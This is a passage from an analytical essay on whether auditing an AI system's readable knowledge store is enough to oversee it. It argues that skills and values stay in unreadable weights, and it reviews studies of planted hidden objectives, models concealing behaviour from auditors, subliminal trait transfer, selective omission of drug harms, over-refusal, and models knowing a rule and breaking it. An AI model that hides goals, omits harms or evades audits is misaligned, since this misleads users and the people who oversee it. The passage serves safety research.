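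## Skills that leave no entry in the store

Reviewers could read every entry in a store, find nothing wrong, and still not learn that the system can write a working program or explain why an experiment failed. Such abilities are one reason to doubt the safety argument's final inference, that people who can audit a system's knowledge can oversee the system.

Dividing 48,217 by 37 involves facts, a procedure and a skill. One of the facts is that 37 × 3 is 111, which a store could hold in a single entry. The procedure is the rules of long division, which would fill a page of text. Reaching the answer, 1,303 with a remainder of 6, also takes skill, which is the ability to produce correct steps that no stored entry states. A person or a language model can recite the rules and still make a mistake partway through.

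| | Fact | Procedure | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 37 × 3 = 111 | The rules of long division | Dividing 48,217 by 37 |
| History | Napoleon's date of birth | How to convert a date from the French Republican calendar | Deciding which of two conflicting memoirs to believe |
| Laboratory work | The temperature at which a sample keeps | A written protocol | Working out why the protocol failed |
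| Where a reviewer finds it | One entry | A passage, if the store holds passages | In what the system does |

The boundary between skill and stored knowledge depends on what the store contains. If someone added an entry with the answer to this division, the system could look it up instead of calculating it. But there are too many possible divisions to store every answer.

### The middle of a chess game

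Chess programs have used readable stores for decades. An opening book lists positions from the first moves of a game, with recommended replies. An endgame table covers positions with only a few pieces left and gives the result of perfect play from each. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. They are too large for anyone to read in full, but a reviewer can look up any entry and understand it.

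Between the opening and the endgame, the program has to work out its own moves. In the simplest version, it uses a function E(s) to estimate how good a position s is for the player whose turn it is, and looks n moves ahead:

V₀(s) = E(s)

Vₙ(s) = max over legal moves m of −Vₙ₋₁(s after m)

The minus sign is needed because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so four moves by each side give 35⁸, or more than two trillion, possible sequences, most of which real programs skip. In most leading programs, E is now a neural network, so the judgement that decides the middle game is stored in its weights.

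Two programs could share a book and a table but have different versions of E. One might lose to a decent club player while the other beats the world champion, and a reviewer who read only the stores couldn't tell which was stronger. Deleting entries wouldn't reveal much either. If someone removed the Sicilian Defence from the book, a strong program might still play it, because its search can find the same move. Similarly, a capable model can infer a restricted fact from permitted ones.

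A log of the game would list book lookups for perhaps the first dozen moves, table lookups for the last few, and nothing for the moves in between. An auditor could see which moves relied on skill, but not why the program chose them.

The endgame table is also an example of entries replacing skill. A program with the table plays a difficult ending perfectly by looking up each move, instead of relying on search and judgement to win. Developers can't extend the table to the middle game because the number of positions grows enormously with each added piece.

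### What LMLM and Evolve leave in the weights

The LMLM's database holds only facts about entities, and Zhao and colleagues say that questions needing several steps of reasoning are outside the model's current scope. To answer where Napoleon's mother was born, the model has to look up (Napoleon, mother), get "Letizia Bonaparte", and then look up her birthplace. The store can hold both facts, but it has no entry for the step of combining them in that order. An auditor who saw the two queries in the log could guess the plan. The log would help less with an essay on why Napoleon lost at Waterloo, which might use dozens of lookups and depend mostly on how the model weighed the facts it retrieved.

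Zhao and colleagues checked whether moving facts into a database had damaged the LMLMs' other abilities. On five tests of general language understanding, the LMLMs did about as well as ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. A model can therefore have millions of its facts moved to a database and keep abilities that an auditor won't find described there.

Using a store well also takes skill. When Zhao and colleagues gave an ordinary 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model retrieved Wikipedia passages, its score on the short statements of T-REx rose from 28.4 to 75.8, but its score on the biographies of FactScore rose only from 15.2 to 20.1. The passages may have suited the short statements better. But copying one word from a passage is also much easier than writing a biography that accurately reflects several passages, and the researchers observed that small models often struggle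 to use retrieved text and get distracted by irrelevant parts of it.

Evolve, the system in which a small local model answers from sections written by larger teacher models, provides more direct evidence. The local model labels each query as factual, coding or conversational, and only factual queries go to the store. Hovagimian let coding queries skip the store because the teachers' sections tended to describe software without giving working code. The local model wrote materially worse code when it had to work from those sections. Arithmetic also skips the store because the system classes it as conversational, so the division above would not trigger a lookup.

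The store had greatly improved the same model's answers to factual questions. The contrast with programming fits the distinction between facts and skills, but it partly reflects what the teachers wrote. A store of good worked examples might have improved the code. Hovagimian also leaves for future work a mode that would treat stored sections as hints. The result is therefore decent evidence that descriptions can't substitute for programming skill, but weaker evidence that no store could help.

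Evolve's log also depends on how well the local model sorts questions. Hovagimian does not trust this 2-billion-parameter model to judge which questions it can answer correctly, because it gave confident wrong answers to 28% of 250 MMLU questions. Yet the same model's labels determine which questions reach the store. If it mislabels a factual question as coding, the question bypasses the store and there is no lookup to log.

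When a question does reach the store, the model rewrites it as a search text that could be an entry in a textbook's index. It is instructed to replace specific values with the general concept behind them. If someone supplies a set of measurements and asks whether a protein will stay folded, the search text might be something like "thermodynamics of protein folding". This improves the search, but the lookup record contains only the subject. The core model does the calculation on the user's numbers, and an auditor would need the saved question and answer to know about it.

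### Why developers can't mask a skill

Developers can mask Napoleon's birthplace from an LMLM's training loss because they can identify the returned value that states it. For division, it isn't clear which tokens to exclude. If they masked only the final answers, the model could still learn from the intermediate steps. If they masked those steps too, they would remove most of the arithmetic from the corpus, which is closer to filtering out a whole subject than to masking a fact.

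Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found evidence that a skill is spread over many training documents. They applied influence functions to two language models, the larger with 35 billion parameters. For each question, they ranked a sample of training documents from most helpful to most harmful, then compared the rankings for factual questions with those for reasoning questions.

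Some of the reasoning questions required the same procedure with different numbers. A document that influenced the answer to one of these questions tended to have a similar influence on the others. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned the procedure from documents that demonstrate it, since a document that contained only one answer would not help with the rest.

On average, the models also depended less on any single document when they reasoned than when they recalled a fact. The researchers divided the documents' influence by the information in each answer, so that long or surprising answers didn't count for more. On this measure, the documents together usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, and influence varied less from one document to another. The contrast was clearest in the larger model.

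A few factual questions were exceptions, with lower total influence than for reasoning, possibly because the sample included the relevant page for some facts but not others. The models are also old by now. Still, the pattern makes sense, because removing the only page that states someone's birthplace could remove the fact from the weights, while removing one page of worked divisions would barely affect the skill.

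Newer training methods probably make skills even harder to trace. Developers now often have a model attempt many problems and reward it for correct answers. The model learns partly from text it wrote itself, so there may be no outside document to keep in a store instead.

### Where the unreadable part goes

Drexler hoped that a shared store of structured knowledge would make AI systems easier to interpret and correct. One reader raised an objection he called "conservation of computation". He argued that a learning system left to itself would probably represent the world in complicated ways that people can't easily follow. He inferred that if developers make the system use simple graphs of understandable pieces, and it can still do everything it could before, the complicated processing must still be happening in whatever part of the system they left unconstrained.

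He also expected this to get worse. As long as the hard-to-read representation is useful, training will tend to fit it in somewhere, and better training methods will do so more effectively. He thought readable representations could give people a broad idea of what a system was doing, but he doubted that they could support detailed guarantees.

Drexler said he didn't understand the phrase "conservation of computation", but agreed that it matters how a system distributes its computation, learning and sources of information, because this shapes where its knowledge ends up. He mainly disagreed with the idea of one general agent that learns everything. Learning to drive doesn't teach an agent advanced quantum physics. Developers can give each agent enough resources for its own tasks, without giving it orders of magnitude more, and send difficult problems to separate services.

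Drexler accepted that agents that act skilfully or converse fluently might need opaque networks. He expected the shared store to hold programs and planning strategies as well as facts. A stored calculator program would make the division above auditable, because the log could record the numbers and the result, but the core model would still have to recognise that the problem called for division.

If the reader is right, making one part of a system readable without losing performance should leave the rest doing just as much unreadable work, and forcing that work into readable form should make the system perform worse. If Drexler is right, a narrow task should need only a small unreadable core, and an agent built for that task should do poorly at unrelated ones.

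The objection is too strong if taken literally. A chess program with an endgame table uses no hidden judgement in the positions the table covers, and it plays better than before. Moving facts into a database had a similar effect in the LMLMs. When they wrote their own queries, they predicted unseen Wikipedia text better than ordinary models of the same size, with perplexity 1.98 points lower on average. With the database off, they completed fewer T-REx statements correctly than those models, so the facts had not all moved to another part of the network.

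The objection is stronger where a system has to decide what to do with facts. Co-LMLM kept its stored values readable, but its accuracy fell sharply when it also had to write its queries as ordinary questions. Evolve wrote worse code when it had to work from readable sections. Both systems performed better when their developers left the difficult part in the network.

Some evidence supports Drexler too. Llama 2 7B, which had no database, scored only 2.1 points higher on FactScore and 2.4 points higher on T-REx than an LMLM about one eighteenth its size. Zhao and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because their model trained only on Wikipedia and Llama trained on broader text. But it suggests that an operator who needs only factual answers could use a much smaller core model, which would presumably be worse at programming or planning. Removable modules such as GRAM's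 are another way to limit a particular skill.

Much depends on whether developers will build systems that way. The largest companies mostly sell general models that use the same weights to write code, do research and hold conversations. Drexler thought unitary agents would not be competitive as service providers, but so far the market looks more favourable to general models than he expected. For those models, I would give more weight to the reader's objection, at least until someone shows that a readable store lets their developers use a much weaker core.

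*QNR Prospects* (2022), a blog review of Drexler's longer report on these graphs, describes a related disagreement about how to divide a system into parts. Some people would let training find the divisions, while others would guide it towards divisions that humans understand. The reviewer reads Drexler as thinking that much of this guidance can come from language, since people already have words for the distinctions they find useful.

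An inspectable store works well for a concept like "birthplace". It is less promising for skills, because people often can't put into words what they are doing. Chess players can talk about pawn structure and king safety, but a strong player's judgement of a position goes beyond what those terms capture, and nothing requires a neural network to use the same terms. *QNR Prospects* tentatively suggests that concepts stored separately stay about as easy to inspect as the store grows, while a belief in one large network becomes harder to find as the network grows. Even if this is right, it helps only with what developers have managed to store separately.

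### How much dangerous competence is skill

If the store is clean, an auditor can conclude that certain facts are not available through lookups, but this does not establish an upper limit on what the system can do. How much this matters depends on whether the task of concern requires rare facts or general ability.

Computer security is probably the clearest case of a task that depends on ability. An operator can restrict entries about known software flaws, but a flaw that nobody has discovered has no entry. A system has to find it by reading the code and working out how it could fail. Deleting every entry about known flaws might slow the system down, but would leave most of that ability in place.

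Biology is a more mixed case because some dangerous work may depend on details that appear in very few documents, and a store with access controls is well suited to restricting those. But written protocols leave a lot out, and a novice who follows one may fail for reasons it doesn't mention. A model that can diagnose the failure could help that person more than one that can only recite the protocol. The diagnosis might draw on general scientific reasoning that no filter would remove, because ordinary research needs it too.

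To find out how much each contributes, researchers would have to vary the facts and the skill separately. They could give a weak and a strong core model the same harmless troubleshooting problems, with and without the relevant reports. These results are invented:

| Problems solved | Without the reports | With the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Weak core model | 5% | 15% |
| Strong core model | 40% | 70% |

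Withholding the reports from the strong model lowers the score by 30 points, while replacing the strong model with the weak one and leaving the reports available lowers it by 55. The reports add 30 points to the strong model's score but only 10 to the weak model's, so no fixed share of the result comes from facts. An operator who locked the reports and then audited the store would find nothing wrong, but the system would still solve 40% of the problems.

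O'Brien and colleagues varied the facts available to filtered models by giving them abstracts of biology papers, but their questions didn't test troubleshooting. The comparison in the table would need problems whose solutions aren't in the reports. It would also need two core models that differ in general ability but not in what they remember about the subject, and such a pair is hard to arrange. Zhao and colleagues note that there has been little work on benchmarks that separate knowledge from reasoning.

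The comparison matters because operators can replace a core model without touching the store. Hovagimian presents this as an advantage, since a system's accumulated knowledge survives an upgrade. But suppose an auditor approves a store in January and the operator installs a stronger core model in June. By the figures in the invented table, the system without the reports would go from solving 5% of the problems to solving 40%, with every entry unchanged. The auditor would have to test the new model with the store it will use, and again with lookups off.

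Training can also move material from the store into the core. Drexler pointed out that a system can rely on a store without constantly consulting it, because developers can train a network on the store's contents for common operations. That would make answers faster, but it would also turn stored procedures into skills that the model uses without a lookup. The log could then become shorter while the system became more capable.

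## Values and motives that leave no entry in the store

Replacing the core model can change how a system uses its facts, even if the new model is no more skilled than the old one. For an auditor's purposes, a model's values are the dispositions that determine what it looks up, how it weighs the results and what it tells the user. Calling them values doesn't imply that the model feels or consciously wants anything. If a model reliably plays down bad news about one company, an auditor needs to know, whatever the cause.

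### One trial record, two answers

Suppose two systems have identical stores, and a user asks each one whether a new migraine drug works. Both core models send the same query and receive the same record of a hypothetical trial. Half of the 400 patients took the drug. Migraine days fell from eight a month to five for patients on the drug, and from eight to seven for those on placebo. Twelve patients on the drug developed liver damage, compared with one on placebo.

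Model A reports the benefit and the liver damage. Model B reports only the benefit.

| What the auditor checks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Query sent and record returned | Identical | Identical |
| Does the record support every statement in the answer? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the answer change if the record is removed? | Yes | Yes |
| Important findings that reached the user | Two of two | One of two |

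The lookup records match line for line. Faithful attribution doesn't expose Model B either, because it traces the statements in an answer to their causes, and the problem here is a missing statement. The auditor has to start from the record and check which of its findings the answer includes:

coverage = important findings reported / important findings in the returned entries

A program can calculate this if the operator saved the answers with the log. Language models may do it fairly well, since automated judges caught most omissions in text written from triples.

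Deciding which findings are important is harder, because every summary leaves something out and different readers need different things. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a framework for checking summaries of clinical trials, sets separate requirements for doctors, patients and insurers. A summary for patients, for example, should avoid language that minimises adverse findings. Model B could pass a crude coverage check by writing "94% of patients had no liver problems", which is true and includes the finding but makes it sound like good news.

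A single omission is also weak evidence of motive, because the model may just be careless. Suppose Model B leaves out serious harms in 40 of 100 answers about one manufacturer's drugs, but in only 10 of 100 answers about other drugs. The difference could be due to favouritism, or the manufacturer's drugs might have harms that are easier to overlook. To find out, the auditor can change only the manufacturer's name in the returned record and run the model again. If the new answer mentions the liver damage, the name was affecting what the model reported. A readable store makes this test easy, but the auditor must first suspect that the manufacturer's name matters.

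### When the lookups show a motive

An LMLM would look up the drug's effect on migraines, then its side effects, instead of receiving the whole trial record at once. If Model B skips the second lookup, the log shows a difference that it didn't show before.

An auditor could calculate how often a model that looks up a drug's benefits also looks up its harms. A rate of 95% for most manufacturers' drugs and 60% for one manufacturer's would be worth investigating. If a user asks for a summary of a drug trial and the model first looks up who employs the user, the auditor should also find out whether the answer depends on the employer.

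Skipped lookups can have innocent explanations. The user may have asked only about benefits, or a small model may not have realised that side effects were relevant. The auditor would have to compare similar questions, which is harder with Co-LMLM's vector queries.

Training could also remove this evidence without improving the answers. If developers penalise a model for skipping the side-effects lookup, it may learn to make the lookup and ignore the result. The log would look better, but the user still wouldn't hear about liver damage, so any reward for complete lookups should also depend on the answer.

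### Safe documents, unsafe answers

Carefully reviewing a store may not make the model that uses it safer. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, each with and without five paragraphs that a BM25 search had found in Wikipedia. When they supplied the paragraphs, they told the models to use only those. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe. Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe with retrieval. For example, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were unsafe rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

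Harmful paragraphs explain only a little of this. Two language models screened the retrieved text and found harmful material in 5.3% of the sets of five. An and colleagues then separated the results:

| Unsafe answers | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
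| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

The researchers read a sample of the unsafe answers and found two ways safe paragraphs had led to them. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, as when it turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In other cases it added harmful material from its own weights, though it had been told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training on ordinary questions carries over poorly to summarising documents.

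Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights should help with the second problem, because the model would have less of it to add. It wouldn't help much with the first, because the harm came from what the model did with a passage about police work that no sensible reviewer would delete.

A follow-up study makes the finding about safe documents look less general. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) wrote harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer and put 346 of them to five open models. They supplied the documents directly, so search quality could not affect the results. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful answer. When the documents covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer, three models returned to roughly their usual level of unsafe answers or below, Phi-4 was slightly less safe than usual, and only Qwen-2.5-7B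 was clearly less safe. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused if it had no documents. With related documents, it noted that they didn't contain the answer, then supplied steps from its own knowledge.

Irrelevant documents made the models safest, so a longer input can't explain the effect by itself. But many of the refusals in that condition cited a lack of information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that evaluators should distinguish a model that is unable to answer from one that is unwilling. Gemma-7B, for example, looks safe in the table, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in its documents.

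If a store is restricted so that the model has no access to the virology reports, the model may refuse every dangerous question about virology because it can't answer, and an auditor could mistake this for good values. The model may answer if a user pastes in a report, so the auditor should also test it with the restricted material available.

### Finding a goal that developers hid

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find a motive that researchers had planted in a language model. The motive was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those biases and to conceal this. The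 model also exploited biases described only in the documents, so it had apparently learned the general aim.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. The training data helped a great deal because it contained the documents describing the biases, and a team that had noticed something odd could search for them. But the teams with the data also had the weights, so comparing the four teams can't show how much each kind of access contributed.

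The planted model's behaviour depended on facts as well as a motive. If the 52 biases had been only in a knowledge store, a reviewer could have read them there. The log would also have shown the model looking up what reward models score highly before it wrote a recipe, which is a strong clue to the motive. But the motive to score well with the reward model would still have had no entry. A motive that needs no unusual facts, such as favouring whatever the user already believes, might leave no clue in the store or the log.

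Later methods have made this model easier to expose. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. On an open replication of the planted model, the tokens that changed most included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language that featured in another bias), and the method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an added auditing persona that can draw on the main model's internal states and that detected the concealed behaviour with 96% accuracy. Both methods need access to the weights.

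Success on one planted model may not carry over to others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour, similar to Model B's, is summarising information in ways that promote the model itself. Another is withholding information when users might harm animals. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most effective extra tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%.

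The investigator did much better when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it than when they had learned from examples of it. Among models also trained not to confess, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from examples. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge from a model's general training.

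### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can help an auditor only if the auditor can recognise what matters in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this may be impossible. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then trained a student, a second copy of the original model, on the numbers. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training. Some harmful dispositions passed to students in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

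The teacher and student start from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why this matters. Let θ₀ be the shared weights, and let the trait change the teacher's weights to θ₀ + δ. For a small δ, the teacher's output on an input x differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

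Δθ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

δᵀΔθ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whether x is about owls or numbers. But the calculation doesn't show that the student will move far enough to prefer owls. If the two models start from different weights, J also differs and the guarantee no longer holds.

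A teacher model's preferences can also pass to a student model through ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teachers paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral one. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. The effect was much weaker for some animals, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

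Other follow-ups suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the adapter's size and the prompt, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, report that a trait can also pass through the scores a judge model gives during reinforcement learning. They detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

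For a knowledge store, the danger comes mainly from training on model-written text. A system like Evolve reads the sections its teachers write but doesn't train on them, so this mechanism would have no weights to change. But a developer might later fine-tune the core on those sections to reduce lookups. If the teacher and the core came from the same base model, a trait could pass to the core through sections that reviewers had read and approved. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly. A store's provenance records could identify the model to test.

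Auditors would also have to look beyond the teacher's known traits, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up related traits. Technical defences are still limited. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) discusses a method by Narang and colleagues that combines several datasets for the same task, so that a trait carried by a minority of them doesn't appear in the answers. The method doesn't stop a model from learning the trait from any one dataset.

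### Writing the values into the store

A developer could respond by putting the values in the store too. One entry might be a rule that the model must report a drug's serious harms whenever it reports the benefits. Reviewers could read the rule, the operator could update it for every core model at once, and the log would record when the model retrieved it.

But the model also has to follow the rule, and its tendency to do so is in the weights. An and colleagues incidentally measured this tendency for one simple rule. They gave models the same readable instruction to answer harmless factual questions using only the supplied documents, then supplied irrelevant ones. A correct answer therefore almost certainly meant that the model had disobeyed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 2.9%, compared with 21.1% for Llama-2-70B and 28.8% for Phi-3-Medium.

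A model can also know a rule thoroughly, say it agrees with the rule, and do something else. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose ships for an imaginary trading company. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter in 90% of cases.

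The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The model followed the charter in only 13% of cases. Yet its answers still showed knowledge of the clauses, and stated a preference for following rules over making money, about as often as the other version's did. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning before making the profitable choice.

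Baines and colleagues trained their charter into the model's weights, whereas a stored rule would be in the model's input when it makes a decision. A rule in the input might influence the model more, so the 13% is not an estimate for stored rules. But the experiment does show that an auditor can't infer how a model will behave from its ability to recite and endorse a rule, and retrieval guarantees only that the model has the rule's text.

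A model may also need examples to follow new rules. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The model followed those two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The improvement was smaller when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a second model, reading the charter raised the figure only from 26% to 37%.

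An operator can test a stored rule by reversing it. If the reversed rule is to leave out serious harms and the model follows it, the entry governs that behaviour, but anyone who can edit the store could then make the model hide harms such as liver damage. If the model reports the harms anyway, users have some protection against a malicious edit, but that protection comes from values in the weights, which no reviewer can read. A developer might reasonably want stored rules for details such as the format of a warning and, for honesty about serious harm, trained dispositions that a stored rule can't override.

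### Keeping the text out of training

A store might also help with values indirectly, because text that a model only reads while answering should shape its dispositions less than text it trains on. A retrieved story about a deceitful AI leaves the input when the conversation ends, whereas training on the story changes the weights used for every later answer. Work on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues gives this some support. They found that number sequences that pass on a trait through training did not reliably do so when placed in the prompt.

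To test how much the training text matters, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the writing about AI. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being replaced. The researchers had generated thousands of synthetic documents about situations similar to those in one set of questions, but none for the other set.

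| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the models trained on ordinary text may have had only a weak preference either way. The fall to 9% is much clearer evidence that training text can shape a disposition, and scores also fell on questions without matching documents. Some of the benefit remained after later training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

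However, the model trained on extra misaligned examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after this later training, so bad examples in pretraining don't always do lasting damage. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a simple test, and that their models are far behind the leading ones. The charter experiment is another reason for caution, since a small amount of conflicting training can undo this kind of effect.

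These results only partly support the reply. Removing writing about AI from training helped, and a developer could keep that writing in a store for users who need it. But adding good examples helped much more, and those only work if they are in the training text. The design that worked best therefore put the desired values into the weights, where auditors can't find them by reviewing the store.

Current LMLMs also do little to keep this kind of text out of training. In a story about an AI that deceives its developers, loss masking might hide the company's name but leave the deception. The claim that language models often cheat on their training rewards has no entity or date to mask, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment in which documents containing this claim made models cheat more.

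Retrieved text can still affect an answer while it is in the input, as the Wikipedia experiments showed, and one bad answer may be enough to cause harm. None of these experiments directly compared learning from documents through training with looking them up. That comparison would train one copy of a model on a set of documents, let another copy look up the same documents, and test both on questions with the documents present and absent.

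### Whether a smaller core is easier to examine

Even if the values have to stay in the weights, moving the facts out could plausibly leave fewer weights to search, so researchers who study a network's internal states would have less unrelated material to sort through. A small LMLM came close to Llama 2 7B on factual tests, so the reduction could be large for a system that only answers factual questions.

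No one appears to have published a measurement of whether moving facts from the weights into a store makes interpretability easier. A small network can still be unreadable, as GRAM's modules are. Removing facts might also make some motives harder to find. *Diff Mining* exposed the planted model through words such as "chocolate", which came from facts the model had learned about reward models. If those facts had been in a store, the weights might have contained fewer such clues, although the lookup log would have contained more.

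Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason not to expect too much from internal access alone. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that inspected or altered internal states raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary conversation. It often failed to turn a real clue into the right hypothesis, and a smaller core wouldn't necessarily fix that.

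Researchers could test the idea by planting the same hidden behaviour in an LMLM and an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text. Auditors would examine both with the same tools and time limit. A second comparison, between the LMLM and a larger ordinary model with similar factual accuracy, would show whether the LMLM's smaller size helps. The models would have to be large enough to learn the behaviour. When Baines and colleagues tried their charter documents on a model of 4 billion parameters, about ten times the size of the largest LMLM pretrained from scratch, its behaviour did not change at any dose they tested.
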